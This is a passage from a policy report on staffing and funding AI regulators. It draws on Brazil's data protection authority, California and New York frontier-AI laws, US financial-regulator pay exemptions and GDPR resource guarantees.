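The government proposed its own version of the authority in December. *EM nº 00239/2018 MP* (Colnago Junior, 2018), the planning minister's note to the president, argued that the country needed the body to be fully working when the data protection law took effect. The minister also promised that the authority would cost nothing extra, because its posts would come from other federal bodies. Congress confirmed this arrangement in July 2019. The law created the authority "sem aumento de despesa" (without increased expenditure) and placed it inside the presidency. The authority could fill its posts only if the annual budget law expressly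 allowed it.

The authority regained its lost power before it regained its posts. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), the lower house's updated text of that law, records that the president vetoed the suspension and prohibition powers a second time and that Congress overrode him in December 2019. The authority may use them only after it has imposed a lighter penalty in the same case. When Congress restored these powers, the authority had no board or organizational structure, so nobody could use any of its powers.

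A decree in August 2020 finally set up the authority's structure. Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 10.474, de 26 de agosto de 2020* (2020) lists 36 posts that moved from the economy ministry, of which 16 were management and advisory posts and 20 were functions open only to existing permanent civil servants. The directors took office in November 2020, about seven weeks after the data protection law came into force, although the planning minister had promised a working authority on the law's first day.

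The authority, known as the ANPD, then grew by borrowing. Its president, Ortunho Junior (2025), in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, gave the lower house these figures:

| Year | Civil servants | Budget (million reais) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | not given |
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
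| 2026 (proposed) | not given | 15.6 |

Including contractors and interns, the workforce was 218 people in September 2025. The discretionary budget, which covers running costs such as computer systems, premises and contractors, fell by 63% between 2022 and 2025 while the number of civil servants doubled. Ortunho Junior estimated that the agency needed 24.7 million reais in 2026 to continue as it was, and 39.0 million to expand. The proposed budget was 15.6 million, the smallest of the twelve federal regulatory agencies and about half the next smallest.

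Borrowed staff achieved a good deal. They wrote the rules on penalties, security incidents and international data transfers, and published technical studies on subjects such as facial recognition and generative AI. Between 2021 and 2025 the authority finished 27 inspections, had 55 more under way, imposed six sanctions and received 1,471 reports of security incidents from organizations. The small number of sanctions is weak evidence of low capacity, because the authority's policy is to seek corrections before it punishes. But relying on borrowed staff for specialist work is risky, because the bodies that employ them may want them back. They also come from the existing civil service, which probably has few machine learning engineers.

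In October 2022 a new law moved the authority out of the presidency and made it a separate public body. A provisional measure of September 2025 then turned it into a regulatory agency with its own career track and 200 specialist posts. Congress made this permanent in February 2026. According to the official gazette's text, Imprensa Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), the government paid for the 200 specialist posts and 18 management posts by abolishing 797 vacant jobs for administrative agents elsewhere in the civil service, again "sem aumento de despesa". The law created another 26 management posts separately. It also lets borrowed staff remain at the agency without new permission from their home bodies.

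Exchanging vacancies is cost-neutral only on paper, because empty posts cost nothing. Filling 200 specialist posts at the lowest salary in the law, 17,726 reais a month from April 2026, would cost about 43 million reais a year before benefits. The agency still needed approval and money to hire anyone, and a public examination to choose them. In May 2026 it asked for an examination to fill all 200 posts, according to MLex's *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam* (2026). Malagolini (2026), in *Concurso ANPD 2026 autorizado*, reported the government's approval in June. Gullino (2026), in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*, reported that by 1 December the plan was for 50 immediate vacancies, with the tests in 2027. The first career specialists will therefore arrive more than eight years after the veto and fill a quarter of the posts in the law.

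A law protecting children online, which the agency also enforces, took effect in March 2026, before the new specialists arrived. The agency ran a selection in 2025 for up to 213 temporary staff, who may fill part of the gap. In December 2026 it opened the post of head of security incident investigations to people outside the civil service, at 14,420 reais a month. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, put this at about half of what private companies pay an information security manager. The salary is also about a fifth less than the lowest salary for the new specialists, so an outsider in that job could earn less than the most junior career regulator.

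The 2026 law still does not guarantee technical staff. It requires post holders to have a university-level education and describes their work as regulation, inspection and research, but it reserves no share of the posts for engineers or data scientists. The agency could legally fill all 200 with lawyers. This matters for AI because, according to Ortunho Junior, the agency is preparing to become the central regulator in Brazil's planned national system for AI. Its practical experience with AI companies includes a regulatory sandbox with three start-ups, which falls far short of evaluating a frontier model.

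Brazil's history only partly fits Huber and McCarty's trap, because politicians did eventually reform a weak authority, which is unlikely in their model. They did so when they gave it the task of protecting children online, which had far more public support than data protection had in 2018. Supporters of an under-resourced regulator may do better to wait for a similarly popular new task, though they cannot count on one, than to ask for posts every year.

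### California and New York

An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' safety certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division but kept a Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, to update the bill's thresholds and set rules for auditors. Without staff, a board of appointees can approve audit rules but cannot evaluate models. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties for poor safety practices before harm occurred.

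The concessions may have helped the bill through the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of by how people used them. Removing the division did not address that objection. Before giving up a proposed body, negotiators should find out what the person who can block the bill objects to.

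In the same month, Newsom asked for the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents and suggested that existing regulators might be able to handle many of the risks it uncovered without new AI-specific powers. They also advised reviewing existing powers to find gaps.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows that approach and creates no new regulator. Developers of frontier models report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to its definitions. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to meet the strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework.

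Because California divided this work between existing offices, its law could take effect on 1 January 2026 without waiting for a new agency to hire staff. But no single office is responsible for building a technical team. The emergency office receives the incident reports, and lawyers in a different department decide whether to sue. Someone has to notice when a developer's account of an incident is implausible, but the statute does not assign any evaluation staff to do this. Without a new agency, there is also no budget line that a legislator could use to check whether the state has hired such staff.

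In New York, by contrast, bargaining added a dedicated office. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act without one in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, the law gained an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers, to assess large developers and report on them every year. The duties on developers start on 1 January 2027.

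This could be a good trade for technical capacity. A $10 million penalty deters very little if nobody at the regulator can detect a violation, while a permanent office can accumulate knowledge about each developer. But bank examiners are not model evaluators, and neither New York's law nor California's gives the state a general right to test a developer's model itself, so the office could spend all its time reading documents.

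| | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Duties start in January 2027 |
| New body | A nine-member board, no division | None | An office in the financial regulator |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Guaranteed technical posts | None | None | None |

Much of what the statute leaves open will depend on the New York office's budget. At the Institute for Progress' rate of about $456,000 per employee, a budget of $5 million, for example, would pay for 11 people. They would have to write the rules, handle incident reports and prepare the annual report before they could examine any evaluations.

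### When a cut is justified

A narrow mandate can suit a small staff. In the earlier example, testing twelve models a year for three risks took about 6.5 FTEs, so a team of six would fall behind. If legislators dropped one of the risks, the testing would take about 4.4 FTEs, leaving the team some time to update the tests. A regulator that tests properly for two risks is more useful than one that tests superficially for three, provided that another body covers the third risk or the legislature openly accepts that nobody does.

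In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature can also do better without an expert agency if the problem is predictable or the officials' aims are very far from its own. In those cases, the harm from giving officials discretion can outweigh the benefit of their expertise. Frontier AI changes too fast to be predictable. How far officials' aims differ from the legislature's depends on whom the agency hires, and the legislature can address this through appointments and reporting duties before it resorts to removing powers.

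Cuts that avoid duplication can also be reasonable. If a cybersecurity agency already tests software for the government, a second team in an AI regulator would compete for the same few specialists. Many people also believe that agencies regulate better when they have no other job. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, describes how policymakers overhauled the responsible regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan, each time to sharpen their focus. He treats the belief behind those reforms as a claim that needs testing, and drafters should too before they use it to remove tasks from a bill. The case for separation in AI is weaker than it looks, because the people who build tests for research or standards are often the same people a regulator needs to judge a company's results.

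A constitutional objection can make a cut unavoidable, but it seldom requires everything that is cut in response. Brazil's government objected that Congress had proposed the data protection authority when only the president could. A presidential proposal for the same authority would have solved that problem. The later proposal put the authority inside the presidency and forbade new spending, neither of which the objection required. When an opponent raises a legal problem, negotiators should ask for the smallest change that would solve it and treat any further cut as a separate request. If they do give up posts, they should also remove the matching duties from the text, so that the law does not promise supervision the regulator lacks the staff to provide.

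## Setting pay: the record of financial supervisors

A new regulator with a mandate and approved posts still has to offer salaries that specialists will accept. Since 1989, Congress has let a growing group of US financial supervisors set their own pay instead of using the general government pay scale, which has produced a long record of the exemption's effects. Most of the evidence concerns lawyers, accountants and examiners, so it applies only indirectly to hiring engineers.

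### How a pay scale binds

Most white-collar employees of the US federal government are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. A post's duties determine its grade, and employees move up the steps mainly through years of service. Base pay in 2026 runs from $22,584 to $164,301, according to My Federal Retirement, a private website. Locality pay adds a percentage that depends on the local labour market. It is 33.94% around Washington, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, and 46.34% around San Francisco, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*.

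The total cannot exceed the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* sets that at $197,200. This pay cap makes the upper steps identical. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, a Dallas table from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose scale matches the General Schedule, shows the last three steps of grade 15 all at $197,200. The same arithmetic for the other two cities gives a worse result:

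| Area | Top step without the cap | Steps of grade 15 that pay $197,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | $209,100 | 8 to 10 |
| Washington | $220,100 | 6 to 10 |
| San Francisco | $240,400 | 3 to 10 |

In San Francisco the last two steps of grade 14 reach the cap as well, so an experienced engineer there could accept a promotion to grade 15 and receive no raise. A cap also left about 70% of the government's senior executives with the same basic pay in 2003, according to *Human Capital* (2006) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

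Equal pay near the top may also reduce effort. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Joseph Kalmenovitz (2021) followed enforcement lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those who stood to gain more from a promotion took part in more enforcement cases, especially cases of severe misconduct.

The cap is far below what AI companies pay. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000, two and a half times the federal cap. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. The gap may also be growing. Under OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, federal base pay rose by 1% and locality percentages stayed at their 2025 levels.

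Agencies can add bonuses to salaries, but total pay is also capped. According to Mahmood, an agency may pay an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays within level I of the Executive Schedule. That level is $253,100 in 2026. An engineer at the $197,200 salary cap could therefore receive a bonus of at most $55,900 in a year, even though 50% of that salary is $98,600.

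### Three exemptions

Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) in August 1989, after hundreds of savings-and-loan institutions failed. The act let several banking supervisors set their own pay so that they could compete for qualified applicants, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). The U.S. Code required six agencies to tell each other and Congress what they paid and to "seek to maintain comparability". Two of them, which supervised national banks and savings institutions, started their new pay programmes in January 1991, 17 months after the law passed, as GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991) reports. These supervisors were funded by charges to the firms they oversaw, so they did not have to wait for an appropriation.

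The SEC stayed on the General Schedule until 2002. Its officials told GAO that its staff earned 18% to 39% less than comparable staff at the other financial regulators, and often 50% less than people in similar private jobs. About a third of the staff left between 1998 and 2000. To keep staff, the SEC had already used retention allowances at almost seven times the government-wide rate and obtained special pay rates for its main professions. But employees on a special rate could not also receive locality pay, so their advantage shrank each time locality pay rose unless the SEC applied for a new adjustment.

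The new law of January 2002 let the SEC set pay for all its employees, in the words of the U.S. Code, "without regard to" the general rules on grades and salaries. It also required the SEC to seek pay comparability with the FIRREA agencies. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) points out that those agencies had no such duty toward the SEC.

The president signed the law on 16 January 2002, but by 1 March Congress had provided no money for the SEC's raises, and the president's 2003 budget request included none. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) reports the SEC chairman's warning that even more staff would leave without the money. One experienced lawyer had already told the agency that he was leaving because of the delay. The SEC introduced its new pay scale in May 2002, but Congress did not fully fund it until the large appropriation of February 2003, 13 months after the law was signed and after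 the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. An unfunded pay clause can therefore do harm by raising the expectations of the staff it is meant to keep.

The third exemption came in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau took over consumer protection work and staff from regulators, including the Federal Reserve, whose main concern was the soundness of banks. It would have struggled to keep those employees if it paid them less. The act therefore lets the director set salaries and requires pay and benefits "at a minimum" comparable to those of the Federal Reserve Board for the same class of employee.

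The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's pay clause is stronger than the SEC's because it sets a floor, where the SEC only has to "seek" comparability, and because its benchmark, the Federal Reserve Board, sets its own pay. The bureau had the money within months because it draws its funding from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation. But the clause protects only salaries, and in 2025 the administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

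### What changed at the SEC

Turnover at the SEC fell sharply around the time of the pay reform. The table combines figures for attorneys, accountants and examiners from GAO and from *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Hillman 2003).

| Fiscal year | Turnover | Pay rules | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15% | General scale, some special rates | End of the technology boom |
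| 2001 | 9% | General scale, special rates updated in March | Recession |
| 2002 | 6% | New scale from May | Weak job market |
| 2003 (to July) | about 4% | New scale | Budget up 45% from February |

Six of the eleven percentage points in the fall from 15% to 4% came before the SEC had any power to leave the General Schedule, so citing the full drop would overstate the case for a pay clause. Most of fiscal 2002 also passed before the new scale began, though some employees may have stayed in expectation of it. Hillman credited the new pay only in part and warned that the economy could also explain the decline. The SEC's chairman gave different figures, 8% in 2001 and 1.5% in 2003, according to Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004). He may have counted a different group of staff or of departures.

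The economy alone can move turnover by a few percentage points. GAO found that 6.2% of the workforce moved or resigned from nine financial regulators in 1991, a recession year, and 8.8% did in 1997, during a boom. Most of these regulators could already set their own pay. *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) found the same pattern in the career histories of banking regulators, more of whom left for the private sector in booms. It also found that better-educated regulators stayed for shorter spells.

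The SEC had the same problem again twenty years later. According to The Block's *Government report* (2022), its attrition rate rose from 3.8% in fiscal 2020 to 6.4% in fiscal 2022, when workers across the economy were changing jobs, and reached 20.8% among senior officers. The pay exemption was in force throughout. An AI regulator should expect a worse version of this problem, because it will probably be founded during a boom in the industry it hires from.

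The reform probably reduced turnover at the SEC, but by no more than about five points, and the weak job market must account for some of that drop. Even a small effect can be valuable when training takes a long time. The SEC estimated that new employees needed about two years to become fully productive, and hoped that better pay would keep them for a year or two beyond that. An employee who stays four years instead of two gives the agency two fully productive years instead of almost none.

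Vacancies are harder to interpret, because Congress created many new posts at the same time as the raise. The SEC had about 250 to 280 unfilled positions in 2001 and 782 in September 2003, after the raise, because it had received money for 842 additional posts. The number had fallen to 454 by March 2004, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004), but by then Congress had also freed the agency from competitive hiring procedures for accountants, economists and examiners. The SEC could not say what the raise had cost, since many new employees joined on the higher scale. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had authorized $102.7 million for the raise, or roughly $32,000 for each of the agency's posts in 2002.

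Accountants remained scarce even at the higher pay. The division that reviews company accounts filled only 56 of its 193 vacancies between September 2003 and March 2004. Officials blamed Sarbanes-Oxley, because companies needed accountants to comply with the act, and the new board it created to oversee auditors was hiring them too. An AI law that requires developers to evaluate their models could likewise increase demand for evaluators just as the regulator starts to recruit them. The regulator would do better to fill its senior technical posts before that requirement takes effect.

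None of these figures measures the quality of applicants. The closest evidence is the chairman's remark, reported by Government Executive, that the SEC had refused to hire people "simply to fill chairs" and wanted highly accomplished accountants. A regulator that can wait for better candidates may have more vacancies than one that takes whoever applies, so a legislature should not judge a pay reform by vacancies alone.

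Better pay also left other complaints unresolved. In the 2001 survey, 78% of former staff called pay an important reason for leaving, but 57% said the same of poor promotion prospects and 51% of poor administrative support. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that employees were more satisfied with their pay than in 2001 but less satisfied with their supervisors and the appraisal system. The 2004 survey excluded anyone hired in the previous three years, so it does not cover people attracted by the new salaries. In 2013 GAO concluded that the SEC's organizational culture was hindering its work.

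### A randomized test of public salaries

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of pay in the SEC's history because other things changed too, but they could in a Mexican experiment. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a federal programme that was hiring about 350 development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The programme advertised the same job at 106 recruitment sites and randomly assigned each site a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and interest in public service. The programme also randomly chose which qualified applicants received offers, so the researchers could measure how pay affected acceptance as well as applications.

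The higher salary attracted more capable applicants, who scored better on the intelligence test and had earned about 22% more in their previous jobs. They were at least as interested in public service as the applicants at the lower salary. The higher salary raised the share of selected candidates who took the job by about 15 percentage points, from about 43%. It helped most in the municipalities that applicants found least attractive.

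The experiment is strong evidence that pay changes who applies for a public job, but weaker evidence about scarce specialists, because even the lower Mexican salary was more than most people in those areas earned. The federal cap of $197,200 is well below the median AI salary that Mahmood cites. Raising it by a third, as in Mexico, would give about $263,000, still only about half of that median. A raise of that size might therefore attract fewer extra specialists than it did development agents.

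The Mexican programme also had a test that could identify the better applicants. A high salary attracts weak candidates as well as strong ones, and a new AI regulator has nobody to judge their technical work until it has hired its first experts. The researchers assessed the applicants but did not measure how well those hired later did the job.

Whether higher pay puts off people with public motivation probably depends on the job. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno studied recruitment in Uganda for village health promoters, a new and unfamiliar job. When the advertised earnings were higher, more people applied, but the most public-spirited people were less likely to apply, apparently because they saw the job as more about money than helping. An AI regulator is also a new kind of employer, and it could reduce this risk by describing the safety work as prominently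 as the salary.

### Objections to higher pay

No government can match the AI companies' pay, as critics of pay exemptions point out, but the SEC did not match Wall Street either. Its officials expected to lose staff to private firms and wanted only to keep them longer. In the 2001 survey, about three-quarters of staff were satisfied with their jobs overall, and one wrote that student loans were the only reason they would eventually have to leave. A regulator can recruit people like that, along with academics and non-profit researchers, at well below industry pay, but a salary of $197,200 is unlikely to attract a specialist who has just started a family in San Francisco.

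For some candidates, having to sell their shares is a bigger obstacle than the salary, and exempting a regulator from the pay scale does not remove that obstacle. Mahmood notes that people who join the government from AI companies may have to sell most of their shares in technology firms to avoid conflicts of interest. Shares make up much of the pay at these companies, so an employee who expects them to double in value could lose more by selling than any public salary would make up.

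A second objection, which the history supports, is that exempting one agency from standard federal pay rules is unfair to the others. FIRREA raised pay at the banking supervisors, and the SEC then cited the resulting gap to argue for its own exemption. Congress exempted a housing finance regulator in 1992, the SEC and the futures regulator in 2002, and the CFPB in 2010, and each exemption strengthened the case for the next. For AI, the most immediate risk is inside NIST, which houses CAISI. If only CAISI could pay more, it might recruit measurement scientists from NIST's other laboratories, and the government as a whole would gain little.

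Comparability clauses are meant to stop agencies from outbidding each other. GAO found very little movement among nine financial regulators between 1990 and 2006, with only 16 people moving from one to another in 1997. Officials partly credited the clauses. But the figures begin after FIRREA, so they can't show whether poaching was common before. The main competition came from outside the federal government, since 86% of the 15,627 people who left voluntarily left federal service altogether.

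Movement between regulators and private employers also raises the concern that officials may go easy on firms they hope to join. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) examined this in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, using the careers of SEC lawyers who had worked on accounting cases. On average, lawyers who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because a strong record made them more valuable, but the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Lucca and his co-authors found that regulators moved to the private sector more often when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that firms hire them for what they know.

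These results are only partly reassuring for AI. Many law firms compete for SEC lawyers, but a model evaluator may have only a few developers to work for, all of which the regulator supervises. An evaluator who leaves also takes knowledge of the regulator's unpublished tests with them.

Higher pay can trigger legal restrictions on what officials do after they leave. US law bars former employees from lobbying their old agency for a year if their basic pay reached 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule. In 2026 that is $197,220, only $20 above the General Schedule's cap, so the rule would cover most specialists on an exempt scale with higher basic pay. Some officials avoid the rule by keeping their pay below the threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that federal salaries bunch just below it, and that regulators who stayed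 below it issued fewer and less costly rules. A drafter who raises pay should therefore base the restriction on type of job instead of salary, so that nobody can escape it by declining a raise.

### Choosing a pay clause

A drafter has four main tools, and each fails in different circumstances.

| Tool | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability clause | Ties pay to that of named agencies | The named agencies pay too little for the skill, or no money follows |
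| Exempt posts | Removes posts from the general grades and cap | The agency is slow to adopt its own scale or cannot afford it |
| A limited number of high-paid posts | Allows a few salaries near market level | The number is too small, or the rest of the team leaves |
| Retention bonuses | Pays people to stay for an agreed period | A cap on total pay leaves little room, or the bonus budget is cut |

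A comparability clause needs a suitable benchmark. Bank supervisors were a good one for the SEC because they employed the same professions. Few of them employ people who test AI models, so an AI regulator that matched their salary for a "computer specialist" could still pay too little. The wording also leaves agencies much discretion. According to GAO, the financial regulators' locality payments in San Francisco ranged from 25% to 47% in 2006, although all of the agencies were seeking comparability. The law could instead require the regulator to survey the pay of model evaluators every year, including those at companies and non-profit testers, and to pay at least a set percentage of what they earn.

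A pay exemption for all staff, like the SEC's, is the simplest to administer and avoids resentment between colleagues, but it costs the most. The sum authorized for the SEC's raise was about 13% of the agency's authorized budget for 2003, and much of it went to professions that were easier to hire than engineers. Restricting the exemption to technical staff would save money, but the statute would have to define technical staff, or managers would have a reason to label policy posts as technical.

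Creating a small number of high-paid posts is cheaper still. Mahmood proposes that Congress let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, modelled on a Pentagon programme. Paying 20 people $400,000 instead of $197,200 would cost about $4.1 million a year before benefits. That is affordable but not trivial, at 15% of the $27 million the administration requested for CAISI in 2027. These posts suit the researchers who design tests and judge other people's work. They don't solve the problem of keeping the larger team that runs the tests, whose members would see colleagues earning twice as much. A statutory limit on the number of posts also goes out of date, so the law should let the regulator request more without a new act.

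Retention payments work best when the employee owes something in return. The SEC repaid part of an employee's student loans in exchange for three more years of service. It made 384 such repayments in fiscal 2004 for about $3.3 million, an average of $8,600 each, and few recipients left early, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006). Some recipients would have stayed anyway, so the payments retained fewer people than these figures suggest. A few thousand dollars would make no difference to an AI evaluator with an offer of $500,000. The General Schedule's limit on total pay rules out a much larger bonus, so a drafter who relies on bonuses would also have to lift that limit.

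All four tools depend on money. The pay clause should come with its own budget line, large enough to cover the higher salaries, and a deadline for starting the new pay scale. It should also require the regulator to report how many candidates declined offers because of pay and how long technical staff stayed. The SEC's reform left Congress without a clear account of what the raise had cost or whom it had attracted.

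## Guaranteeing resources in law: the record of data protection authorities

After Congress allowed the SEC to pay more, the agency waited 13 months for full funding. A legislature can try to prevent such a gap by creating a legal duty to provide adequate resources. The European Union did this in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Every member state has the same duty to resource the authority that enforces the GDPR, so the staffing of these authorities is a fair test of how well such a guarantee works.

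### What Article 52(4) promises

Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires each member state to give its authority the "human, technical and financial resources", buildings and equipment necessary to do its work effectively. The next two paragraphs let the authority choose its own staff and entitle it to a separate public budget. Brazil's law, by contrast, forbade any new spending on its authority.

The GDPR requires member states to give data protection authorities the "necessary" resources, but it does not define "necessary". It sets no number of posts, no formula linking resources to workload and no deadline, so a finance ministry can always reply that the current budget is enough. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that budget officials in four states had refused increases because the authority's functions had not changed.

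An authority has no easy remedy when its government gives it too few resources. The European Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state and take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission decides whether to do so. In April 2020 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, asked the Commission to open procedures against 27 states, as Brave announced in *New data on GDPR enforcement agencies reveal why the GDPR is failing*. A year later, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) was still urging the Commission to act in its report *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021). If the Commission did act, it would have to persuade judges that a particular number of staff was too low, and the law gives no figure to compare it with.

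Article 52(4) of the GDPR does give authorities an argument to use in budget talks. One official told FRA that the authority had to keep reminding the budget ministry of what the GDPR requires. The combined budget of the EU's authorities, excluding the UK's, rose from €162 million in 2016 to €294.6 million in 2021, according to ICCL. But the GDPR also gave the authorities many new tasks, and governments would probably have funded some of these without Article 52(4). The annual increases shrank every year after 2018, which suggests that governments treated the money as a start-up cost.

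### Counting the technical staff

Brave asked each authority how many employees with a technical background worked on investigations or enforcement, excluding those who maintained the authority's own computers. Its report *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) counted 305 such posts across the EU and the UK, including vacant ones. Seven national authorities had two or fewer. The authorities in Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia relied on outside consultants.

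Agence Europe's *Lack of resources of data protection authorities contravenes GDPR, according to Brave* (2020) reported that five of the 28 countries had more than ten specialists, but Brave's report gives six: Germany, Spain, France, the UK, Ireland and Greece. Greece probably accounts for the difference. Its total of 12 included five people whose start the Covid-19 outbreak had delayed, so at most seven specialists were at work there.

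Even 305 is a generous count, because Brave included policy, research and certification roles that focus on technology. Roughly half of the UK's 22 posts were in a policy and innovation unit, which had a data ethics adviser and several policy managers. Few people in that unit would have examined a company's software.

ICCL's count a year later found 293 specialists among 3,014 staff, or 9.7%. Brave's earlier figure of 305 included vacancies and 22 posts in the UK, which had since left the EU, while ICCL's excluded both. Without the UK, Brave's figure would have been 283, including vacancies, so the number of specialists at work in the remaining countries must have grown by more than ten. Only five countries had more than ten specialists, down from six in Brave's count, a drop that the UK's departure alone would explain.

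Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner wrote both reports, and both organizations campaign for stronger enforcement, so the second count is not an independent check on the first. But the authorities supplied most of the figures themselves, and ICCL compared them with other sources. The larger weakness is that neither count measures what the specialists could do. An authority with four excellent engineers might investigate a company better than one with ten people who write guidance.

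### Why the posts stayed few

FRA interviewed 70 people at the authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Most were heads of authorities, officials responsible for international cooperation, or officials who handled complaints and investigations. Interviewees in only six states thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory work. Interviewees in almost ten states said their authority had too few technology experts.

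Pay was a common explanation, as it was at the SEC before 2002. At least eight authorities trained technology specialists and then lost them to private companies. One interviewee complained that national rules barred the authority from paying specialists more, although some other public agencies could. Article 52(4) does not override such rules, so an authority may be unable to offer competitive pay even if the state increases its budget.

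Recruitment rules caused a separate problem. Several authorities had to hire through general civil service competitions, which attract generalists, and some of the people they hired soon moved to other public bodies. Article 52(5) gives an authority the right to choose its own staff, but that right helps little if the candidates lack the skills it needs.

The authorities' other duties also compete with technical investigations. The GDPR requires them to deal with every complaint, however minor, and one authority told FRA that complaints had risen by 80% in two years. Complainants can go to court if an authority ignores them, but nobody can sue it for failing to open an investigation of its own. Many authorities therefore put complaints first and gave up some of their own investigations. Some also could not afford portable forensic equipment for inspecting a company's computers on site.

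Access Now's *Alarm over weak enforcement of GDPR on two year anniversary* reported that nine of 30 authorities were happy with their resources in 2020. According to FRA, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, found that 24 authorities considered themselves understaffed in 2022 and 23 in 2023. Twenty authorities called their funding insufficient in 2023.

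Public bodies nearly always want more money, so these answers are weaker evidence than the accounts of work the authorities had stopped doing. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers said resources were sufficient.

The EDPB has the same difficulty. Its *Clarity in action* (2026) lists 47 secretariat staff and a 2025 budget of €8.8 million. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the secretariat, said that her advice to herself in 2018 would be "to start bigger, in particular with staff budget requests". She had asked for little at first, and the workload outgrew the staff, although the secretariat obtained an increase for 2026. A new AI regulator that makes a modest first request could face the same problem, because budget officials tend to start from last year's figure.

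### Ireland, Germany and the UK

Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. This lead authority investigates cases and sends draft decisions to the other authorities concerned, which can object. Ireland leads for Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, so a small country supervises much of the technology industry for the whole EU.

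The table combines figures from Brave and ICCL with complaint times from the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

| | Ireland | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border cases as lead authority, 2020 | 127 | 92 | 56 |
| Technology specialists, including vacancies, 2020 | 21 | 101 | 22 |
| Lead cases per specialist | 6.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
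| Annual budget | €19 million (2021) | €94.7 million (2021) | €61 million (2020) |
| Median time to close a complaint | 3 months | More than 3 months | Not covered |

The case numbers are undercounts because the EU's shared database leaves out complaints that people send directly to a lead authority in another country. The table also omits the domestic cases that the specialists work on. Even so, the gap between Ireland and Germany is far too large for these omissions to explain.

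Germany's 101 posts are divided among one federal authority and a separate authority for each region, with two in Bavaria, so each authority has fewer than six on average. Ten of the federal authority's 22 technical posts were vacant. A test that needs a cryptographer, a network engineer and a data scientist on one team is hard to run when they work for different authorities. However, German authorities adopted 3,261 decisions with corrective measures in 2022, more than those of any other country. Many small offices may be better suited to handling a large number of ordinary cases than a few very difficult ones.

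The UK provides the clearest evidence that funding alone does not produce technical staff. Its authority's budget rose from €30 million in 2018 to €61 million in 2020, but only 3% of its 680 staff were technology specialists. The French and Spanish authorities each had more specialists with about a third of the budget. By 2021, ICCL counted 13 people in the UK authority's cyber investigations team, or 1.7% of its full-time staff.

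The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but removed its resource guarantee, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 52 GDPR Independence* shows. The removal cannot explain the low share of specialists in 2020, when the guarantee still applied. The UK could comply with the guarantee and still have so few technical staff, because the clause never required a particular number.

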